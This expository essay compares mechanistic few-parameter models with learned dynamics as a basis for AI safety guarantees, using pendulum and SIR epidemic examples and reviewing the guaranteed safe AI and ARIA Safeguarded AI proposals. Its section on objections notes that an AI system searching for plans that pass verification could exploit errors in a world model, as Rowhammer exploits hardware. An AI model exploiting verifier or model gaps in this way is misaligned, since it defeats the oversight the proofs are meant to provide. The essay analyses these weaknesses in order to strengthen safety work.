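# Mechanistic models with few parameters versus generic learned dynamics as a basis for safety guarantees

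## World models, parameters and the sets a guarantee ranges over

A model-based safety guarantee is a proof about a mathematical description of a system, meant to justify relying on the system itself. To certify an aircraft controller this way, an engineer writes equations for how the aircraft moves, then proves that under those equations the controller keeps it within safe limits. The proof doesn't account for anything about the aircraft that the equations omit.

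A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change over time, used to check safety claims. There are two broad kinds. A mechanistic model uses equations to describe how the parts of the system act on one another, with a few constants estimated from data. Generic learned dynamics use a flexible function, usually a neural network, trained to predict the next state from the current one, and do not specify a mechanism. Researchers disagree about which is the better basis for a safety guarantee.

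### What the guarantee covers

Nobody knows the exact model of a physical system, so a careful guarantee covers many candidates at once. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the uncertainty set, the set of models over which the guarantee must hold, and $\varepsilon$ for the highest risk anyone has agreed to accept. The guarantee is then

$$P_m(\text{unsafe outcome}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every model } m \in \mathcal{U}.$$

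The probability is calculated separately for each model and is not averaged across the set, so one model that fails to meet the required probability invalidates the guarantee, even in a set of a million. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of decision problems with uncertain probabilities, describe this as a game. A decision-maker picks actions, an opponent called "nature" picks the most harmful model in the set, and the guarantee is the best result the decision-maker can still secure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems that come with proofs of safety, include the same idea in their definition of a world model. For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, which may contain only one distribution.

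"Unsafe outcome" must also be defined exactly. For example, *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2020) checks an epidemic among 100 people against the requirement that, with probability above 0.1, the infection lasts at least 100 time units and ends by time 150.

If the real system lies outside $\mathcal{U}$, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that system, because it covers only the models in the set. The system may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to think so. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its learned world model predicts no collision there, but forklifts use the shortcut and the robot has never seen them. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, and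 points to an existing rule for learning systems, which keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a change of behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. This guarantee also covers only the models in a set, so it helps here only if at least one of the remaining models includes forklifts.

### One pendulum, written twice

A damped pendulum is small enough to show both kinds of model in full. Its state, the quantities that describe the system at one moment, consists of the angle $\varphi$ and the angular speed $\omega$. The mechanistic model is

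$$\dot\varphi = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -a\sin\varphi - b\,\omega,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The constants $a$ (gravity divided by length) and $b$ (friction) are the parameters: unknown constants in the equations, fixed over time, which someone has to estimate from data. The state changes from moment to moment while the parameters stay put. The structure is the form of the equations, apart from the values of their parameters. Halving $a$ describes a pendulum twice as long. Replacing $b\,\omega$ with $b\,\omega|\omega|$ swaps in a different theory of friction, and that is a change of structure, even though the count of parameters is still two.

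The generic version is a neural network that takes $\varphi$ and $\omega$ and returns their values a hundredth of a second later. With two hidden layers of 64 units each, it has 4,482 adjustable weights. Like parameters, these weights are unknown constants that we estimate from data, but none of them represents friction or length. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any prediction.

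Before any data arrive, one can prove more about the mechanistic version than about the network. Under the mechanistic equations, the energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + a(1-\cos\varphi)$ changes at the rate $-b\,\omega^2$, which is never positive when $b \geq 0$. So for any $a > 0$ and $b \geq 0$, a pendulum that starts at rest at 30 degrees never swings past 30 degrees. This bound covers every member of the uncertainty set, even though the set is infinite. No such bound covers every setting of the network's weights, because some settings make the swing grow without limit. Ruling those out takes either data or a separate proof about the weights that training produced.

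In a clock, however, a mechanism gives the same pendulum a small push on every swing. If released at a small angle, the pendulum swings wider until it reaches the clock's regular amplitude. No values of $a$ and $b$ reproduce this, and the energy argument fails at its first step. A network trained on recordings of the clock could learn the push even if no one had thought of it.

In the position paper *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025) favor physics equations over learned models for robotics. They object to running a physics simulator millions of times to train a black box that only approximates the simulator. They argue that physics has a short description and carries over between domains, and they contrast it with two robot networks of 7 and 55 billion parameters, each trained on about a million demonstrations. The contrast is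 loose, since those networks choose actions rather than predict states. Arriaga and colleagues also concede that physics-based controllers of this kind need an environment that someone has completely specified in advance. The clock pendulum is an example of what happens when that specification is incomplete.

### The epidemic

The running example from here on is an epidemic in a closed population of 1,000 people, where nobody enters or leaves. Everyone is susceptible, infected (and so infectious) or recovered (and so immune), which gives the model its name, SIR. The state is the triple of counts $(S, I, R)$, with $S + I + R = 1{,}000$, and the epidemic starts at $(999, 1, 0)$. Only two things can happen, at random moments and at rates that depend on the current state:

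| Event | Change of state | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | $(S, I, R) \to (S-1,\, I+1,\, R)$ | $\beta S I / 1000$ |
| Recovery | $(S, I, R) \to (S,\, I-1,\, R+1)$ | $\gamma I$ |

Over a short interval, the probability of an event is its rate multiplied by the interval's length. Britton and Giardina (2014), in *Introduction to statistical inference for infectious diseases*, derive both rates from what individuals do. Each infectious person has close contacts at rate $\beta$, each with someone picked uniformly from the population. A contact causes an infection only if that person is still susceptible, which has probability $S/1000$. Each infectious person recovers at rate $\gamma$ and so stays infectious for $1/\gamma$ on average. The epidemic ends when $I$ reaches zero.

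The ratio

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects while nearly everyone is still susceptible. A large outbreak is possible only if $R_0$ exceeds 1. Britton (2018), in *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference*, plots the model with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ per week, so $R_0 = 2$, and those values will serve here too.

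From this start, the epidemic can reach 501,500 states, with exactly 1,000,000 possible jumps between them. Each jump has its own rate, and the equations determine all of these rates from two parameters. Without assuming the equations, we would have a million unknown rates.

Suilen and colleagues give a small example of the same effect, with three unknown transition probabilities. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, independently of the others, the uncertainty set is a solid cube. If the second must be twice the first and the third must equal the first, the set is only a line segment. The SIR equations similarly reduce a set with a million dimensions to a flat patch with two. However, Suilen and colleagues report that when the unknowns depend on one another across states, even evaluating a fixed policy against the worst case is NP-hard in general (no known method is fast on all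 instances), whereas convex sets without such dependence allow an efficient calculation.

Describing an outbreak with those two rates assumes that people mix uniformly, that they are all equally susceptible, and that infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that $\beta$ stays constant throughout the outbreak. Suilen and colleagues distinguish unknown values that stay fixed from those that may change at every step. If people start avoiding each other halfway through the outbreak, which Britton and Giardina mention as a real possibility, $\beta$ is no longer fixed.

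A model's structure can matter as much as any parameter. If $\beta$ stays at 2 but every infection lasts exactly one week, instead of one week on average, $R_0$ is still 2. But by Britton's formulas, the chance that a single case sets off a large outbreak rises from 0.50 to about 0.80, because the first patient can no longer recover within a day or two, before infecting anyone.

### Chance and ignorance

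Someone who knows $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ exactly still can't predict how an epidemic will go. With one infectious person and 999 susceptible ones, infections occur at a rate of 1.998 and recoveries at a rate of 1, so the first patient recovers before infecting anybody about one time in three. The chance that the infection takes off is $1 - 1/R_0$, or one half. Britton simulated ten epidemics with these parameters in a larger population of 100,000, and five died out quickly. No amount of data about $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would remove this random variation, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

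Not knowing $\beta$, by contrast, is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Badings (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, argues that ordinary Markov models, which use a single number for each probability, capture random variation well enough but do not account for epistemic uncertainty robustly. The remedy in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a review of software for such proofs, is to replace the single numbers with sets of probabilities.

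The epidemic shows how the two combine in a guarantee. Call it unsafe if more than 250 people are ever infectious at the same time, and set $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every model with $\beta$ between 1.6 and 2.0 and $\gamma$ between 1.0 and 1.2, so that $R_0$ is at most 2. In a large population, an outbreak that takes off peaks with a fraction of roughly

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

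infectious at once. At $R_0 = 2$ that comes to about 153 people in 1,000. Chance moves the peak by a few dozen, so 250 is far enough away for the risk to stay well below 5%, and the guarantee holds. Suppose now that the true $\beta$ is 3, with $\gamma = 1$. The peak is near 300, two introductions in three take off, and almost all of those cross the line. The real risk is about 0.66. There is no mistake in the proof; the town was never in $\mathcal{U}$.

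A modeller who doesn't know $\beta$ can assign probabilities to its possible values. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, do this for an SIR model of 140 people. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), a process with random jumps like the one above. They treat the infection and recovery rates as draws from a probability distribution, which might come from asking several experts. Each pair of rates gives a curve for the probability that the epidemic has died out by a given time. A few of these curves alone guarantee nothing about the curve for another pair, so they draw 100 pairs, fit two bands to the resulting curves, and prove with 99% confidence that a newly drawn pair gives a curve inside the wider band with probability at least 79.4%. This probability is calculated under the chosen distribution, so it may not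 hold for the actual disease if the experts were all wrong in the same direction.

The alternative is to treat the ignorance as Knightian uncertainty, which means assigning no probabilities and allowing for every possibility in a set. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 2 or 3, with $\gamma = 1$, the averaged risk of passing 250 is about one third, which meets a limit of 0.4. If $\beta$ may be 2 or 3 but no probability is assigned to either, the limit applies to the worst-case risk, which is 0.66 and exceeds it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the Knightian treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and legibly. The world model would list a set of ways in which each person might behave, and the proof would have to succeed for every one of them. The wider the set, the weaker the bound that anyone can prove over it.

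The uncertainty set in the epidemic example allowed for uncertainty about $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but not about the equations. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to such worries by pointing out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. Britton and Giardina assume uniform mixing, then write a few pages later, "Reality is of course not like that." Assuming that the equations are right reduces the number of rates to estimate from data from a million to two. Does that reduction justify the assumption, and how would anyone find out in time that the assumption had failed?

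## What guaranteed safe AI proposals ask of scientific models

Researchers who propose safety proofs for AI systems want to build them on scientific models because people can read, check and argue about such models. This is a separate reason from having two unknown rates instead of a million. Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of proposals guaranteed safe AI and define it by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier works out whether, or with what probability, the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The result may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer.

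Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Suppose an AI system orders vaccines for the town of 1,000. A verifier could prove from the code alone that the system never orders more than 1,000 doses. To prove that no more than 250 people are ever infectious at once, it also needs a description of how the disease spreads. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possible effects rather than too few. If a vaccination day would bring the whole town into one hall, the model has to include the infections that happen there, which the two SIR rates leave out.

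### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column applies their levels to the epidemic.

| Level | World model | A version for the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A vaccine-ordering system trained on past outbreaks |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts next week's counts |
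| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | A program that proposes epidemic models and finds SIR plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The SIR equations, after epidemiologists have checked every term |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws | SIR, with a proof linking the counts to the physics of people and pathogens |
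| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the system never orders more than 1,000 doses |

The only way to test a black-box simulator is to compare its predictions with what happened. This is impossible if nobody has recorded a situation like the one ahead, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. An epidemiologist auditing a causal model can see that the term $\beta S I/1000$ assumes uniform mixing and object before the first case. But the epidemiologist has to know that the town doesn't mix uniformly.

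Level 4 replaces the auditor's judgement with a proof. An abstraction links a detailed model to a simplified one through a rule that translates each detailed state into simplified states. It is sound if the simplified model allows for everything the detailed model can do in one step.

To see how demanding this is, suppose that the 1,000 people live in two villages of 500 with almost no contact between them, and that 250 people are susceptible, 250 are infectious and 500 have recovered. With $\beta = 2$, the SIR formula gives 125 new infections a week. If everyone in one village has recovered and the other is half susceptible and half infectious, the true rate is about 250. If the susceptible people all live in one village and the infectious people in the other, it is close to zero. The counts are the same in both cases, so a sound model built only on these counts has to allow for every rate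 from about 0 to 250, which makes the bounds anyone could prove with it much weaker.

For the detailed model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using physics, whose best current theories they think are completely accurate within certain domains. The specification would also have to require that the AI system never push anything outside those domains. They admit that the computation would be immense, and that physics alone doesn't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on the starting state of human cells. They also place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because their examples include epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from physics.

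The ranking assumes success at each level, so it doesn't show which level to trust in practice. A neural network that predicted the two villages well would be a better guide to them than an audited SIR model that treated them as one town.

### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) had earlier stated what would have to be true for readable models to be enough, which he calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people can train a world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the period in which advanced AI poses an acute risk, and a group of humans could fully understand the model in the way they understand existing science. He calls the hypothesis speculative, noting that MuZero, a game-playing system, learns the world model it plans with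 under no pressure to make it interpretable.

To allow for Knightian uncertainty, the model would be a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions (convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member). A commenter under the post explains that the hope is to make the set wide enough that, for any harmful plan, at least one distribution predicts the harm, but narrow enough that some useful plan passes under every distribution. The commenter thinks that much of the difficulty is in meeting both conditions, and that a small worked example should be possible if the idea is sound.

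*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, lists what the hypothesis would require. The model wouldn't need physics below the level of quantum chemistry, but nobody can simulate even a room molecule by molecule, so it would have to join separate theories at many scales. Kolly and Segerie don't know how much of the biosphere or human civilization it would have to include. They also see human understanding as a problem, and report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of such sets, that only three people in the world fully understood her series of articles on it. davidad told them the project would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter found that very implausible and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. One of the two later wrote in a review that their main concern was the lack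 of any prototype after two years.

davidad expects that if the hypothesis is false, people will find out before deployment, so that the result is "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible if the failure is that nobody manages to build the model, or that nobody can understand it. It is less plausible if people build a model, understand it, and don't notice that it lacks a mechanism. As Kolly and Segerie concede, a set of models does not cover possibilities that nobody thought of.

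### From the 2024 thesis to the 2026 thesis

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned these ideas into a funded programme, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted workflow that lets an autonomous system operate only within proven limits. AI "copilots" of human or near-human ability would write the mathematical models with experts in each field. Teams of humans would then audit the models, because every later proof depends on the models being right about what can happen. The programme aimed at Levels 2 to 4.

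Dalrymple also set conditions for the first applications. The subject should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the forecast. Infectious disease is on his list of candidates. These conditions are stricter than those implied by the examples in Dalrymple and colleagues. One example is a medical diagnosis system checked against a model of the human body, and the human body seems unlikely to pass the "known in principle" test.

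In May 2026, Ammann changed the plan in the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, cancelling the machine-learning strand and moving its £18 million to tools for writing models and checking proofs. AI had progressed faster than expected, and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The first application is now cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that formal proofs help. In an earlier American military research programme, software with formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. Software is also the easiest case for a world model, because programmers wrote the rules it follows, so modellers don't have to estimate them from data.

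The plan still includes scientific modelling, but in fields such as epidemiology, climate and macroeconomics, Ammann wants models that are more formal and easier to audit, not certified autonomous systems. She writes that these fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". In the epidemic, for example, a consistency check could confirm that $S$, $I$ and $R$ always add up to 1,000, or that two teams' models use the same definition of "infectious". It could not show that people mix uniformly, so the SIR equations would pass the check despite being wrong about the two villages.

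In both versions, software looks for errors after deployment by comparing incoming observations with the world model and flagging data that don't fit. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, the system would then switch to a backup controller. Under the guarantee that assumed $\beta$ of at most 2, the fastest model in the uncertainty set doubles early cases about every five days. In a town where $\beta$ was really 3, they would double about every two and a half days, and close monitoring could catch the difference. But an outbreak that has reached ten infectious people would pass 250 about two weeks later, so the backup controller would have to work within that time.

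### Objections

Sceptics of formal verification point out that engineers have long used physical models without getting guarantees from them. The failure probability of a bridge or a drone is an estimate, usually based on past failures rather than on equations. Defenders of verification can point to any handbook of mechanical design, which gives equations for bearings, gears and springs along with tables of measured constants such as the viscosity of lubricants. Much of the form of the equations comes from physics and the constants come from experiments, so better physics means fewer experiments. An engineer can then prove a bound on the probability of failure.

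These positions differ less than they seem to. The proof can be exact even though the constants are estimates, but it applies only to bearings that match the table. A manufacturer can check the match by testing thousands of bearings under controlled conditions, whereas the town has only one epidemic to check its model against.

The accuracy a model needs also depends on whether anything is searching for its errors. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the attack known as Rowhammer, a program accesses the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which is impossible in the digital model of the chip. An AI system that searches widely for a plan that passes verification could exploit a similar error in a model, even if nobody designed the system to attack anything.

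Another objection is that building a good enough world model takes an AI system nearly as intelligent as the one the model is meant to check. Kolly and Segerie argue that the plan needs AI close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. They think the task is harder than writing papers for a leading machine-learning conference, which they regard as the point where AI could start to improve itself. Their own reply is that AI systems might become capable enough to help before they become too dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but the accurate model could be inside the AI system, in a form nobody can read.

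AI help is also safer for proofs than for models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and has almost no information about the outside world. A simple program can check its proofs, so nobody has to trust the system. An AI system that writes world models needs information about the world, and no program can check whether its equations correctly describe an epidemic. Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at the writing part of this work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She writes that as AI systems take over more of the proof work, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

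Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model this way. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI system, which is one reason they prefer a Knightian set of possible behaviours. They would use stronger models for the engineered parts of the same system, such as its sensors. In the epidemic, suppose people's reactions can move $\beta$ anywhere between 0.5 and 3 from day to day, with $\gamma = 1$. The worst case is a town that never reacts, where $\beta$ stays at 3 and a large outbreak peaks near 300. The verifier therefore can't certify the limit of 250, even if real residents would stay at home as soon as they heard of an outbreak. Removing the worst case from the set would require evidence about how people behave.

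### The argument from few parameters

None of these proposals bases its argument on the number of parameters. The closest that Dalrymple and colleagues come is a remark that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so an interpretable world model may be easier to build than an interpretable AI system. They call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain. The remark compares a world model with a policy, not a mechanistic model with a learned one. Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even in a transparent model of crime or social outcomes, both the free parameters and the structure can hide bias.

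The argument that few parameters make for better guarantees is therefore a reconstruction. It needs five premises:

1. Scientific equations leave only a few constants unknown.
2. The available data can confine those constants to a narrow range.
3. A statistical rule can turn the data into a confidence region that contains the true constants with a stated probability.
4. A verifier can carry that region through the equations to a useful bound on behaviour.
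5. The equations are true of the system, or someone has bounded how wrong they are.

The kind of expert audit that Dalrymple and colleagues want mostly addresses the fifth premise. The other four are questions of statistics and computation, and an expert can approve every term of the SIR equations without answering any of them for a particular outbreak.

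## Why fewer parameters can mean smaller confidence sets

Let $\theta$ be the list of $p$ unknown constants, $\theta^*$ their true values, $m_\theta$ the model that $\theta$ produces, and $C$ the confidence region. Suppose that the equations are true, that $C$ contains $\theta^*$ in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of repeated data sets, and that $P_{m_\theta}(\text{unsafe outcome}) \le \varepsilon$ for all $\theta \in C$. Then the real risk is at most $\varepsilon$ unless $C$ misses $\theta^*$, which happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of data sets.

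This conclusion would hold even for a model with a million constants. Few constants and informative data matter because they keep $C$ small. A region containing every conceivable $\beta$ and $\gamma$ has perfect coverage, but it includes $\beta = 3$ with $\gamma = 1$, where the risk of more than 250 people being infectious at once is about 0.66, so nobody could prove the bound. The case for few parameters therefore depends on whether a small $p$ produces a small $C$.

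### How the region widens with the number of parameters

A standard way to build a confidence region is to keep every value of $\theta$ that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. The likelihood of $\theta$ is the probability of the observed data under $m_\theta$. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for its logarithm and $\hat\theta$ for the value that makes it largest. The likelihood-ratio region is

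$$C = \left\{\theta : 2\left[\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta)\right] \le \chi^2_{p,\,1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

The threshold on the right comes from the chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $p$ squared independent standard normal variables. Such a sum falls below the threshold with probability $1-\alpha$. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that the region's coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ as data accumulate, under regularity conditions that can fail for small samples and some models. For one parameter and 95% coverage, the threshold is 3.84, so the region contains every parameter value that makes the data at least about one seventh as probable as the best-fitting value does.

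With plenty of data, $\ell$ looks like an upside-down parabola near its peak. Its curvature there is the Fisher information, which is $nJ$ for $n$ independent observations that each contribute $J$. If the estimates of different parameters don't interfere with one another, the region extends on either side of each estimate by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_{p,\,1-\alpha}}{nJ}}.$$

Quadrupling the data halves the width. For large $p$ the threshold is close to $p$ itself, so the width grows roughly as $\sqrt{p/n}$.

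| Unknowns | $p$ | 95% threshold | Data needed for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ alone | 1 | 3.84 | 1 |
| $\beta$ and $\gamma$ | 2 | 5.99 | 1.6 times as much |
| Weights of the pendulum network | 4,482 | about 4,640 | 1,200 times |
| One probability for each epidemic state with two possible next events | 499,500 | about 501,100 | 130,000 times |

The row for the network makes it look better than it should, because it assumes that Wilks's theorem applies. The theorem requires one set of weights to fit the data better than all others, but swapping the network's hidden units gives a different set of weights with the same fit.

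Extra parameters can enlarge a confidence set through both the threshold and $J$, and the effect through $J$ is often larger. A modeller who needs only one number, such as the risk of passing 250, can usually build an interval for it with the one-parameter threshold, however many other unknowns the model has. The effect through $J$ arises because, when a model has many unknowns, each observation may carry information about only a few of them. The epidemic is an extreme case.

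### One outbreak, one unknown

A closed population of 1,000 has $1002 \times 1001 / 2 = 501{,}501$ states. In 1,001 of them nobody is infectious, so nothing more can happen. In another 1,000 somebody is infectious but nobody is susceptible, so the next event must be a recovery. That leaves 499,500 states in which the next event could be an infection or a recovery. A table that makes no assumptions about the disease needs a separate probability for each of these states.

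Under the SIR equations, the probability that the next event is an infection is the infection rate, $\beta S I / N$ with $N = 1{,}000$, divided by the sum of that rate and the recovery rate, $\gamma I$. The factor $I$ cancels, and dividing through by $\gamma$ gives

$$q(S) = \frac{R_0 S}{R_0 S + N}.$$

*Epidemics from the Eye of the Pathogen* (Sahneh, Fries and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula and points out that $R_0$ is its only parameter. Once $R_0$ is fixed, the contact rate affects how fast events follow one another but not their order. At $R_0 = 2$ the probability starts at about 0.67, falls to 0.5 when half the town is still susceptible, and ends near 0.29.

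Filling in the table by observation would take far too many outbreaks. Estimating one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes up to $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.01^2 \approx 9{,}600$ visits to the corresponding state. An outbreak visits any given state at most once, because each event either lowers $S$ or raises $R$, and most outbreaks never visit it. For example, the average path peaks at the state with 500 susceptible and 153 infectious people. By Sahneh and colleagues' variance formula, the number infectious at that point has a standard deviation of about 24, so only about one large outbreak in 30 passes through this exact state. Estimating its entry alone would therefore take about 290,000 large outbreaks.

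The single unknown in the formula needs far less. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, gives an equation for the fraction $z$ of a large population that a major outbreak eventually infects:

$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}.$$

For $R_0 = 2$ the solution is $z \approx 0.797$. About 797 people are infected, which makes 796 infections after the first case and 797 recoveries, or roughly 1,600 events. Each event works like the toss of a coin that lands on "infection" with probability $q$, and it carries information $q(1-q)$ about $\ln R_0$. At each value of $S$ the outbreak spends $1/q$ events on average, so that value contributes $1-q$. Adding these contributions from the start, where the susceptible fraction $s$ is 1, to the end, where it is 0.203, gives

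$$1000 \int_{0.203}^{1} \frac{ds}{2s+1} = 500 \ln \frac{3}{1.406} \approx 379.$$

The standard error of $\ln R_0$ is $1/\sqrt{379} \approx 0.051$, so the 95% confidence interval extends $1.96 \times 0.051 \approx 0.10$ on either side of the estimate. One large outbreak therefore narrows $R_0$ to within about 10%, between roughly 1.8 and 2.2.

A different calculation gives nearly the same answer. *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (Larédo and Tran, 2020) covers the case in which the time of every infection and recovery is recorded. The variance of $\ln R_0$ is then about one over the number of infections plus one over the number of recoveries, so 796 infections and 797 recoveries give a margin of error of about 10% for $R_0$. If the modeller wants a joint region for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the threshold rises from 3.84 to 5.99 and the margin for $R_0$ within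 the region widens to about 12%.

Larédo and Tran admit that such complete records are rare, but $R_0$ can be estimated from the final number of people infected alone. Solving Britton's equation for $R_0$ gives $-\ln(1-z)/z$. The final count has a standard deviation of about 29 people, so the estimate is accurate to between 10% and 11%. The final count is therefore almost as informative about $R_0$ as the full record of 1,600 events, although it can't separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

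All of this assumes that the outbreak takes off. When $R_0$ is 2, half of all introductions die out early. An outbreak that ends after three cases gives no more information about the infection rate in a town of a million than in a town of 1,000. Larédo and Tran note that when an outbreak dies out early, the usual estimate of the infection rate does not converge to the true value, even as the population grows without limit.

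### Where the saving comes from

Two assumptions reduce the 499,500 unknowns to one, and we can work out separately how much data each one saves. The first is that each infectious person infects others and recovers at rates that don't depend on how many others are infectious. Under this assumption alone, $I$ cancels as before, and the probability depends only on $S$, in some unknown way. That leaves 999 unknowns, one for each value of $S$ from 1 to 999. Every large outbreak now contributes about two events at $S = 500$, so collecting 9,600 events there takes about 4,800 outbreaks. The formula for $q(S)$ also assumes uniform mixing, which makes infections proportional to $S$ and leaves one unknown.

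| Assumption | Unknowns | Large outbreaks needed to know the peak entry to within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 499,500 | about 290,000 |
| The probability depends only on $S$ | 999 | about 4,800 |
| The SIR formula | 1 | 7 |

The last figure comes from the slope of the formula. A small change in $\ln R_0$ changes $q$ by at most a quarter as much, so knowing $\ln R_0$ to within 0.04 is enough to know $q$ to within 0.01. That requires about 2,400 units of information, and each large outbreak supplies 379. After seven outbreaks, the modeller knows all 499,500 entries to within 0.01, including those for states that no outbreak has visited.

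Those unvisited entries have no direct evidence behind them and depend entirely on the formula, for which Sahneh and colleagues offer only modest support. They plot 24 influenza outbreaks in regions of the United States between 1998 and 2019. The curves peak at different dates and heights when new cases are plotted against time. When new cases are instead plotted against the running total, with both scaled by the outbreak's final size, the curves form similar humps, as simulated SIR outbreaks do. This is encouraging, but the scaling removes much of the variation, and any outbreak that starts and ends with few new cases produces some kind of hump.

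The comparison with the table also exaggerates how much data a generic learner needs. The table estimates each state's probability separately, but a neural network gives similar predictions for similar states, so an observation of a state with 153 infectious people also informs its predictions for the state with 154. Assuming that similar states behave similarly is weaker than assuming the SIR formula, and it could remove most of the table's disadvantage.

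Adding detail to a mechanistic model can enlarge the table without adding parameters. Dividing the infectious period into several stages gives its length a more realistic distribution than the exponential, and if the stages have the same average length, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are still the only unknowns. *Computation of epidemic final size distributions* (2014) reports about 4.6 million states for a model of this kind with four stages and only 100 people.

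### Functions with one parameter and no limits

The number of parameters does not measure how much there is to learn, since even a one-parameter model can be hard to learn. A well-known example is the classifier $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$, which uses its single parameter $\omega$ to label a number $x$ as positive or negative.

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points, placed as favourably as possible, that the family can label in every possible way. The rule "positive if $x$ is greater than $\omega$" has VC dimension 1. It can give a single point either label, but for two points it can never make the left one positive and the right one negative. The sine classifier has infinite VC dimension, because it can produce every labelling of any number of points of the form $10^{-i}$.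 The required $\omega$ is $\pi$ plus $10^i\pi$ for every point whose label should be negative. For example, to label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 positive, negative and positive, we can set $\omega = 101\pi$. The angles are then $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, whose sines have the right signs.

When the VC dimension is finite, a number of examples roughly proportional to it guarantees that any classifier in the family that fits them will also do well on new examples from the same source. No number of examples gives that guarantee for the sine classifier. The likelihood-ratio region also fails for this classifier, because the values of $\omega$ that fit a set of labels form countless separate, narrow intervals, so a parabola can't approximate the log-likelihood.

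Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, goes further and fits any list of numbers with

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where $x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is a position in the list, $\tau$ sets the accuracy in binary digits, and $\alpha$ (here a parameter of the curve, unrelated to coverage) is the only thing to fit. Different values of $\alpha$ draw animals, produce a recording of a man saying "Hello world" or make small colour pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. The trick is storage. In its simplest version, Boué writes each value with $\tau$ binary digits, joins them all end to end, and reads the result as the digits of one number between 0 and 1. Multiplying that number by $2^\tau$ and dropping the whole part brings the next value to the front. The sine formula does the same job with a smooth function.

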